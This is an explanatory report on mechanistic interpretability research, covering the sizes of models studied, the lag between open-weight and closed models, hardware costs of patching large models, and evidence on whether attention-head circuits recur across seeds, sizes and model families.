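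The sample has other limits. All 184 papers are cited by one survey, which concentrates on methods, and researchers often develop methods on small models. The survey first appeared in May 2024, so the figure for that year probably covers only a few months of papers. Some models, mainly relatives of the 2018 model BERT, had no MMLU score, so the team estimated their scores from models of similar size. Recording only the largest model in each paper makes the studied models look bigger than they typically were. The sizes of released models come from a database of notable AI models, which may favour large ones and so exaggerate the ratio. Circuit discovery is also only one of many kinds of research on model internals in the sample.

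### Why later counts are scarce

Nobody appears to have repeated this count for interpretability papers after 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) recorded the size of the models tested in the studies they gathered for a review, but they aimed to map the available tools. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) comes with a file of 57 annotated interpretability papers. Its fields include each paper's year, venue and main method, but not the model studied.

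Finding the right papers is difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many papers from other sciences, such as medical studies that combine machine learning with mechanistic models of disease. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that didn't use those words. A reliable count would need people, or a well-tested language model, to read and sort thousands of papers.

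The evidence for 2025 and 2026 that concerns interpretability alone consists of general judgements and single examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that the findings may not transfer to realistic settings. For instance, many studies examine how a model predicts one token, while people use models to write long passages. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, is typical in its choice of models. It covers 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, half of them base models and half chat models. All the experiments ran in TransformerLens on one GPU with 48 GB of memory.

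### What language researchers use

The largest recent count covers computational linguistics. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the models in each of the 74,029 papers from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. The language model was 94.6% accurate in a hand check of 100 papers.

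Dong and colleagues found open-weight large language models in 22,883 papers, including more than half of those since 2023. Where they could establish the models' sizes, the median was 8 billion parameters and the mean was 24.9 billion, pulled up by a minority of very large models. The most popular sizes were 7 billion parameters (12,198 papers), 8 billion (8,826) and 70 billion (4,605). Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's in 8,788, Mistral's in 5,359, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. A paper can count towards several of these totals, since papers that used open-weight models used a median of three.

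These figures cover all language research, not just circuit work, and include papers that only used a model to label data. The ACL Anthology also leaves out ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, three machine-learning conferences that publish many circuit papers, and the web articles in which Anthropic presents much of its research. Dong and colleagues counted BERT-era models separately, so the median does not include them. The median model in circuit research may well be smaller than 8 billion parameters, since researchers often use GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma 2 2B, but this count cannot confirm that.

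Language researchers who don't study models' internals also choose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters most often. The compute needed for patching and the supply of dictionaries can therefore explain only part of circuit researchers' preference for small models.

Circuit research differs more sharply in its use of closed models. Among papers since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Circuit researchers cannot use these models because no academic can inspect their internals, so much of the field's published work on model behaviour concerns models they cannot study. However, circuit experiments can be repeated for longer. About a third of the papers that used a closed model from these companies relied on at least one that its owner has since shut down, while anyone can still run the 2022 experiments on GPT-2 small with the same weights.

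### From Llama to Qwen

Meta is far ahead of Alibaba in Dong and colleagues' totals, but those totals combine eight and a half years of papers and so don't show a recent change. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, shows the change year by year. Dunivin searched about 21 million scientific articles and identified 157,446, dated from January 2023 to June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in their research. Trained classifiers excluded articles that only mentioned language models and those whose authors had only used a chatbot to help with the writing.

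Dunivin then divided the papers by whether they used one model family or several. Authors who use one family have usually chosen it as their instrument, while those who use several are often comparing models. The shares for the first half of 2026 were:

| Model family | Papers that used one family | Papers that used several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
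| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Llama's share of multi-family papers peaked at 58.7% in 2024, and Mistral's fell from 20.6% over the same period. In single-family papers, Llama's share reached 12.0% in 2025 and then declined. In 2026, Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, and Chinese models, including Qwen, made up 60.5%.

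Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of other researchers of choosing an open-weight model, which would, for example, raise a 40% chance to about 60%. Chinese models accounted for the difference, with an adjusted share of 37.1% among papers with a Chinese affiliation and 9.2% among papers with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models were slightly less common in the first group, at 15.0% against 18.5%. Dunivin therefore warns against reading the rise of open weights as a general turn towards open science.

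Interpretability researchers have moved in the same direction, as the transcoders for Qwen3 and Alibaba's own Qwen-Scope show, but they still favour Gemma. Gemma appeared in only 14.6% of the multi-family papers, yet it made up nearly half of Neuronpedia's list of models. The comparison is imperfect because one figure counts papers and the other counts models listed on a website, and the data come from different months. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that people who study features do not simply use whatever model is popular elsewhere.

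### Which findings rest on interventions

Counting models cannot tell a reader how closely anyone examined them. A paper may only report a model's test scores, or its authors may have changed the model's activations and watched what happened. *Modelpedia* (2026) describes a searchable catalogue that separates these kinds of evidence. Its makers used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about particular models from papers at the 2024 and 2025 ICLR conferences, mostly the latter. They sorted the findings into three types:

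- *Observational*: researchers describe a pattern without measuring it against anything, such as a map that highlights the same part of every image.
- *Correlational*: researchers measure something and compare it across models, layers or conditions, but change nothing inside the model.
- *Interventional*: researchers deliberately change something inside the model, and its output changes significantly.

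Most of the papers relied on correlational evidence, whether they studied open or closed models. Observational and interventional findings were less common and mostly concerned open models, which is nearly inevitable for interventions.

Circuit claims need interventional evidence, so the catalogue suggests that well-supported claims about mechanisms are a minority of published findings about models and come mostly from models that anyone can download. The catalogue is a rough guide because its makers analysed only about the top 15% of papers, ranked by how relevant their abstracts and reviews seemed, and recorded findings as published without judging the methods. The sample also includes vision models. Among language models, researchers most often studied the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, which reflects the years before Qwen's rise.

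### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Academics could fall behind the frontier because developers keep their best models closed, or because researchers don't study the best models they can download. By most measures, the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag between open-weight and closed models from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released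 the weights on November 4, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Earlier gaps at release were similar. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These four or five releases show no steady trend. The true lag is probably longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

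Other methods give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of about four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may be a better guide to ability on new problems. Even ten months is short compared with the age of the models that circuit researchers use most. In December 2026, Gemma 2 was more than two years old and GPT-2 small was nearly eight.

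### The gap between open-weight models and the ones researchers dissect

Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). That is 350 times the median size in Dong and colleagues' count. This ratio compares the largest model with a typical one, so it is not equivalent to the 2024 ratio of 10.3, which compares two medians.

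Much of the second gap comes down to memory. Before a researcher can patch anything, the model's parameters have to fit into the memory of one or more GPUs:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At the common setting of two bytes per parameter, the weights alone require:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | GPUs with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
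| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 |

The largest model in the letter-counting study, Gemma 2 9B, takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which leaves room on a 48-gigabyte GPU for saved activations. Llama 3.1 70B would not have fit on that GPU even at one byte per parameter.

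Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters and all of them must stay loaded. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, and Kimi K3 would need nine servers. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost $144 an hour, or about $48,000 for two weeks. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the requirement to 18 GPUs, or three servers, and the cost to about $16,000. But this kind of compression can change the activations, and the researcher would be studying the compressed model rather than the original.

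Computation is a second obstacle, especially for circuit work. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads, against 144 in GPT-2 small, so patching them one at a time takes 112 times as many runs. Each run also costs about 3,300 times as much, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Together,

112 × 3,300 ≈ 370,000

A search of the attention heads that takes one second on GPT-2 small would take more than four days on Llama 3.1 405B at the same computing speed. Faster approximations to patching reduce the number of runs, but each remaining run still takes a lot of compute.

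Well-equipped groups that study GPT-2 small instead of an 8-billion-parameter model do so more because of known circuits, available dictionaries and habit than because of hardware. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, patching a batch of 32 indirect-object sentences took 0.07 seconds on the largest GPT-2 and 0.34 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Hardware becomes a serious barrier when a model no longer fits on one GPU, and again when it no longer fits in one server.

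Dong and colleagues' data are consistent with this. They used the Gini index to measure how evenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions. The index is 0 when every institution has an equal share and approaches 1 when one institution has it all. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters and between 0.82 and 0.83 for those with up to 10 billion. Fewer papers use the largest models, so more institutions have none, which alone would raise the index somewhat.

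Comparing models by size also overstates how much they differ in ability. Developers keep improving small models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to work on Yi-34B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as a way to study more capable systems without the largest machines. Both models still performed worse than Llama 3.1 405B. A recent 8-billion-parameter model narrows the gap in ability for anything that it and the largest models can both do, but researchers cannot use it to study abilities it lacks.

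### Dictionaries for the largest open-weight models

Companies have done much of the existing interpretability work on very large models. With *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, which it described as the first public ones for a model of that size. Its early experiments suggested that R1 differs in kind from models that do not reason step by step, and that steering it required new techniques. If so, researchers could not have learned this from GPT-2 or Gemma 2.

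Goodfire has also worked on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers modified the software that companies use to serve models to customers so that it also saved activations. In one overnight run they collected 3 billion activations, fewer than a single Gemma Scope SAE was trained on, and used them to look for concepts in the model. The same system let them steer the model in the middle of its reasoning.

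The largest open-weight model with a full public set of transcoders appears to be Gemma 3 27B, which is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Nobody seems to have published a circuit for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. Goodfire has released two SAEs for R1, but they are not enough to draw an attribution graph. They save academics from training their own, but using them on new text still requires running R1, which takes at least nine 80-gigabyte GPUs even at one byte per parameter.

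## Tests of whether a circuit found in one model appears in others

Researchers have to infer how the largest models work from smaller ones, because no circuit seems to have been published for the best open-weight models and outsiders cannot look for circuits in closed models. This inference is sound only if circuits recur across models. Researchers have tested whether they do by varying the prompts, random seed, model size and model family. They have found the same types of attention head in many models, but the heads' positions and importance vary, sometimes even between models that differ only in their seed.

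### What counts as the same circuit

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a paper which reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia 14M link adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from a new random seed, there would be no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A claim that carries over has to be about something other than head numbers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond:

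| Correspondence | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Removing the heads damages the same ability in both models |
| Position | The heads are halfway through the layers in both models |
| Timing in training | The heads appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation to other parts | In both models, the heads use the output of previous-token heads in an earlier layer |
| Geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

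Trott regards function as the only strict requirement. Matches on the other four criteria make it more credible that two circuits are the same, and each criterion can match or differ independently.

Induction heads are Trott's best candidate for a mechanism that generalizes. After a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and raises its score. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at B that the previous token was A. Researchers have found such pairs in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. Trott did not know of any test of their geometry.

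Trott argues that even if researchers can automatically map the circuits in each new model, they will still need a theory to describe how the maps differ. This is a reply to the objection that generalization will matter less as circuit discovery becomes automatic. The objection fails for closed models in any case, because outsiders cannot run the automatic tools on them.

Circuits are also hard to compare across models because the method used to find them affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied two automated methods to the same tasks and models and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that one method found for two different tasks. If two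 teams use different methods and report different circuits in two models, the difference may therefore come from the methods rather than the models.

### New prompts in the same model

The easiest test keeps the model and changes the prompt. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried this on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit supposedly works by ruling out a repeated name, so they repeated both names. Their prompts introduced John and Mary, added "Mary was happy", and ended with "John gave a drink to". A harder version also included "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appeared three times and John twice.

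The table gives the average score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one:

| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Extended circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 small still favoured Mary, by odds of about 8 to 1 when her name appeared twice. The original circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that the procedure attributed to the circuit cannot solve.

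This was a side effect of the test. To run a circuit alone, researchers switch off every path outside it. The original prompts repeated only one name, so the original circuit lets only the second "John" reach the heads that detect repetition. With the other paths off, those heads could not detect that "Mary" was repeated too, so the circuit suppressed John every time. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

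Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found all 26 heads doing the same jobs. The circuit needed the original 110 connections plus ten more for each extra "Mary". These extended circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's score gap.

Nainani and colleagues found good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses its heads, but the description of what those heads do needs revision. The original procedure does not depend on the order of the names, yet the model did better when Mary's name came before John's. They traced this difference to a previous-token head in layer 2 that mostly attends to whichever name comes first.

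*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reached a less favourable result with a wider range of prompts. It varied several tasks, for example by adding a third person or changing the sentence structure, and found a separate circuit for each variant in three models. A circuit from one variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because although Nainani and colleagues found the same heads, their original circuit also misrepresented the model on the new prompts without the added connections.

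Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, show how the same head can take part in different mechanisms. Their method, ACC++, finds out why a head attended to one token from another. Before the model converts attention scores into percentages, the score is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the token that attends, x_s is the residual stream at the token it attends to, and the head's weights determine the matrix Ω. Franco and colleagues split Ω into pairs of directions and calculate how much each earlier component contributes along each direction, calling each contribution a signal. They remove the most influential signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeat this for the heads that sent those signals. This produces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without patching.

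In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect-object prompts formed two groups, according to which name came first. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence. One of GPT-2's name movers, head 9 in layer 9, worked in both GPT-2 groups but received different signals in each. When the correct name was second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

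A study that listed only heads would have reported one circuit here. Franco and colleagues similarly found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but that many of the signals between them were specific to one language. The explanations of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves. By Franco and colleagues' statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful label, compared with 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

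### New random seeds

Two models with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, are about as similar as separate models can be. Trott compared such models by looking for previous-token heads. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] ÷ (n − 1)

A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to token j. If a head gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention in a four-token sentence, it scores 0.8.

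Trott measured every head in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on sentences from ten English stories. In all 36 models, the highest score began to rise steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens at Pythia's rate of about 2.1 million tokens per step. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

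The position of previous-token heads was less consistent. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest ones tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

The agreement on timing is convincing but easy to overrate. Trott chose previous-token heads because they are simple and useful enough to expect in almost every model. Trott also measured only where heads attend, and did not remove any to see what they contribute. Of the 16 checkpoints, 12 come from the first 1,000 training steps, so the study could not date later changes precisely.

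Abilities that need several heads appear less consistently. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes in the same range. They counted an ability as present once the right token became the model's top prediction on a test prompt. Some seeds of the smallest models never learned to repeat a string. All ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but at different times. In models of about GPT-2 small's size, most seeds failed to learn the indirect-object task.

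Baherwani and colleagues also tested why the earlier checkpoints failed. They patched the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint had failed mainly because its heads attended to the wrong positions.

The test for an ability was strict, because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still rank an unrelated word first. But Xu (2026) used a looser test in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* and reports that "GPT-2 124M" scored the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% for OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, so Xu's model appears to be a copy retrained on a newer collection of web text. The best-known circuit in the field may therefore depend on details of one training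 run, including its data and length.

Models trained from different random seeds can learn the same task with circuits in different places. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds on simple stories that sometimes contained a code word to recall later. All six models learned to recall it. In one, recall depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. In the other five models, the method identified heads in the last three of the eight layers.

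### Other sizes and checkpoints of Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a circuit can carry over to larger models. It covers four tasks that small models can do:

- completing a sentence with the indirect object
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- giving an end year later than the start year
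- making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are"

Tigges and colleagues measured performance in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. Using a fast approximation to patching, they looked at each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance with at most 5% of its connections.

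Models of different sizes mostly learned each task after training on a similar amount of text, at about the time the relevant types of attention head appeared. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as slowly as the 160M one.

The heads themselves kept changing during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which promoted the next item in a sequence, lost this role late in training to a head in the last layer. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

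To find out whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in the finished 160M model and split it into three steps. They then measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head:

share = effect of removing the expected heads ÷ effect of removing all heads that could act at that step

The share stayed above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and similar heads produce the answer, and was generally above 50% for the other steps. This held from the time the circuit formed to the end of training, and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These results are strong evidence that the main steps persist, but they don't rule out a second mechanism, because a share of 50% means that half the effect comes from other heads.

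The circuits in the larger Pythia models had duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacked. Larger models generally had circuits with more components. Unlike GPT-2's negative name movers, their counterparts in Pythia mostly help, by lowering the wrong name's score. Name movers are at similar depths in Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists four for Pythia 160M, in layers 8 to 10, and Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's in layers 9 and 10.

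Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, and all their models share a design and training data. They warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, which would make different models less likely to learn the same one.

### Three models from different training pipelines

Xu compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. The last two come from the OLMo project. For each type of head in the indirect-object circuit, Xu picked heads by where they attended, removed them as a group, and measured the change in how often the model's first choice was the right name. The figures are percentage points:

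| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu found similar disagreement on three other tasks. On one, all three models gave a valid end year 99.6% of the time, but removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year lowered that rate by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

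Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its top predictions almost unchanged, but the gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured by that gap, S-inhibition heads matter in all three models.

Backup mechanisms explain some of the rest. Removing Pythia's name movers slightly improved accuracy, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But Xu found that removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while removing both groups lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name. The name movers therefore contribute when other heads cannot make up for them. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so could not separate the effects of design and data from those of the random seed.

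Even induction heads, the strongest candidate for a shared mechanism, vary in importance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a circuit of three to six induction heads was necessary for continuing repeated random sequences in every model tested, up to OLMoE. But the three models at the billion-parameter scale gave the right token only 1% to 5% of the time with the circuit intact, so they had little ability to lose. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which destroyed 3.6% to 63.7% of their improvement on repeated text. In Pythia 2.8B, destroying 97.1% required removing 443 of the 1,024 heads.

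### Pythia and Qwen2.5: whether the type of attention matters more than size

GPT-2 and Pythia use an older form of attention than most current models. For each token, an attention head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much weight each earlier token gets, then adds up their values using those weights.

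In multi-head attention, the older form, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, because a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes. The number of heads in a group is

heads per group = query heads ÷ key-value heads

Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so six heads share each set.

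Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on the indirect-object task, induction and factual recall, such as naming the capital of France. For each model and task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance had dropped by 80%. Fewer removals mean a more concentrated circuit:

| Model | Attention | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
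|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Multi-head | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family knew. Pythia 160M had no measurable induction ability to damage.

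Every Qwen model needed fewer removals than every Pythia model, regardless of size. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts concentration better than size does, and that large modern models may be easier to study than researchers assume, because most use grouped-query attention or something similar. GPT-2 and Pythia would then also be poor guides to how concentrated circuits are in current models.

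Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change, or "phase transition", in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing all the attention heads in Qwen's first layer, layer 0, reduced accuracy by 36.4% in the smallest model but by 97.2% and 92.8% in the two larger ones. The most important head was in layer 4 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the others. On the indirect-object task, the layer containing the most important head changed from 23 to 0.

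The difference between the families is large, but its cause is uncertain. Qwen and Pythia also differ in their training data, training methods and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in their attention. The counts also may not be comparable. Venkatesh explains the result by noting that disabling one shared key-value head disrupts every query head in its group. If one removal in Qwen2.5 1.5B affects six heads, it could do as much as six removals in Pythia. The gap would then disappear on the indirect-object task but remain large on factual recall.

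Layer 0 raises another problem, because heads there help process the input for every task. Xu found that removing five random heads from layer 0 of OLMo reduced its accuracy at continuing sequences, such as days of the week, by an average of 57.5 points. A large drop in performance after removing a layer 0 head is therefore weak evidence that the head stores or retrieves facts. Venkatesh compared the top head with heads in other layers, but a random head from layer 0 would have been a better control.

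*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a different location for the indirect-object circuit. It traced five examples of the task in the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the only head common to all five circuits was in layer 25, near the end of the model. Chat training or the difference in method could explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason not to treat the layer 0 result as settled.

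The evidence for an abrupt change is the weakest part of the study. The study included no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it cannot distinguish a jump from a gradual shift. Venkatesh also gives two figures for the smallest model's factual-recall circuit, eight removals in the text and one in the results table. If the table is right, the circuit did not become more concentrated as models got larger, but only changed layer.

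### Whether features match across models

Features are harder to compare than heads because a feature depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds share only some of their features, so low overlap between the dictionaries of two models would be weak evidence that the models differ. More training data may not solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries can behave alike without having the same features.

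One solution is to use a single dictionary for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a small adapter for each model that translates its activations into a common form. It then trains one SAE, with 32,768 features, on the translated activations of four models. Exactly 32 features are active at a time. When two models processed the same text, the Jaccard index of their active features was between 0.59 and 0.61. For two sets of 32, an index of 0.6 means that 24 features are shared:

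24 ÷ (32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6

Two random sets of 32 would almost never share any items. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. One feature responded to numbers in every model, and another to various nationalities.

This is the most direct evidence that different models represent much of the same information in ways that a simple translation can align, but it is weaker evidence that they have the same features. The adapters are meant to make the models' activations match, so they may account for some of the agreement, and a shared dictionary may favour features that are easy to translate. Overlap in active features also does not show that the models use a shared feature in the same way. To test that, researchers would have to change the feature in each model and compare the effects on the output.

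*SharedSAE* (2026) also builds one dictionary for several models, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves features from one model to another. If these methods prove reliable, academics could reuse one set of feature labels across many open-weight models instead of labelling each new dictionary.

### How far these results reach

Function has the most support of Trott's five kinds of correspondence. Previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads appear in several families, but their contribution to a given task varies widely. Timing is similar across Pythia models for simple heads, but less so for abilities that combine several heads. The relations between heads in the indirect-object circuit held across Pythia's sizes, but Xu's results suggest the heads may be arranged differently in other families. Layer position matches only roughly across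 models, and head numbers do not match. None of these studies tested whether matching heads have similar weights.

A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small can therefore reasonably expect another model that does the same task to contain some of the same types of attention head. Predicting which types matter most, or what removing them would do, is much riskier.

The largest model in any of these circuit comparisons has about 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. The tasks are also simple enough for a small model, and none requires written multi-step reasoning. Even if a circuit appeared in every model tested so far, those models would be an unrepresentative sample. Trott points out that most available models were built to serve research or commercial interests, not to cover the range of possible models.

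## Whether findings from small models hold in frontier systems

Circuits traced in models of up to 7 billion parameters may not exist in systems hundreds of times larger. Most direct evidence comes from companies, because only a closed model's owner can patch its activations. Google DeepMind published a study of a closed model in 2023, and Anthropic published one in 2025. Other researchers have since tried to repeat parts of Anthropic's work on open models, with some successes and some failures. How much the failures matter depends on what the small-model research is meant to show.

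### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A study of a small model can support four kinds of claim about larger ones:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A method works | Patching can find the heads behind a task | A model in which researchers can check the answer |
| A mechanism can exist | A language model can pick a rhyme before it writes the line | One well-tested case in any model |
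| The mechanism exists in a particular larger model | Claude 3.5 Haiku picks rhymes this way | Measurements inside that model, or a pattern across many models that justifies a prediction |
| A larger model is safe | Nothing in Haiku will cause serious harm | Evidence about every mechanism that could cause harm, on every kind of input |

Evidence from GPT-2 small is enough to support the second claim and, within limits, the first. The third is a prediction unless someone examines the larger model, and supporting such a prediction takes many examples. Suppose researchers pick ten models at random and find a circuit in all of them. If only 74% of models had the circuit, this would still happen about one time in 20, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Real samples are weaker evidence than random ones because they leave out the closed models that the prediction is about.

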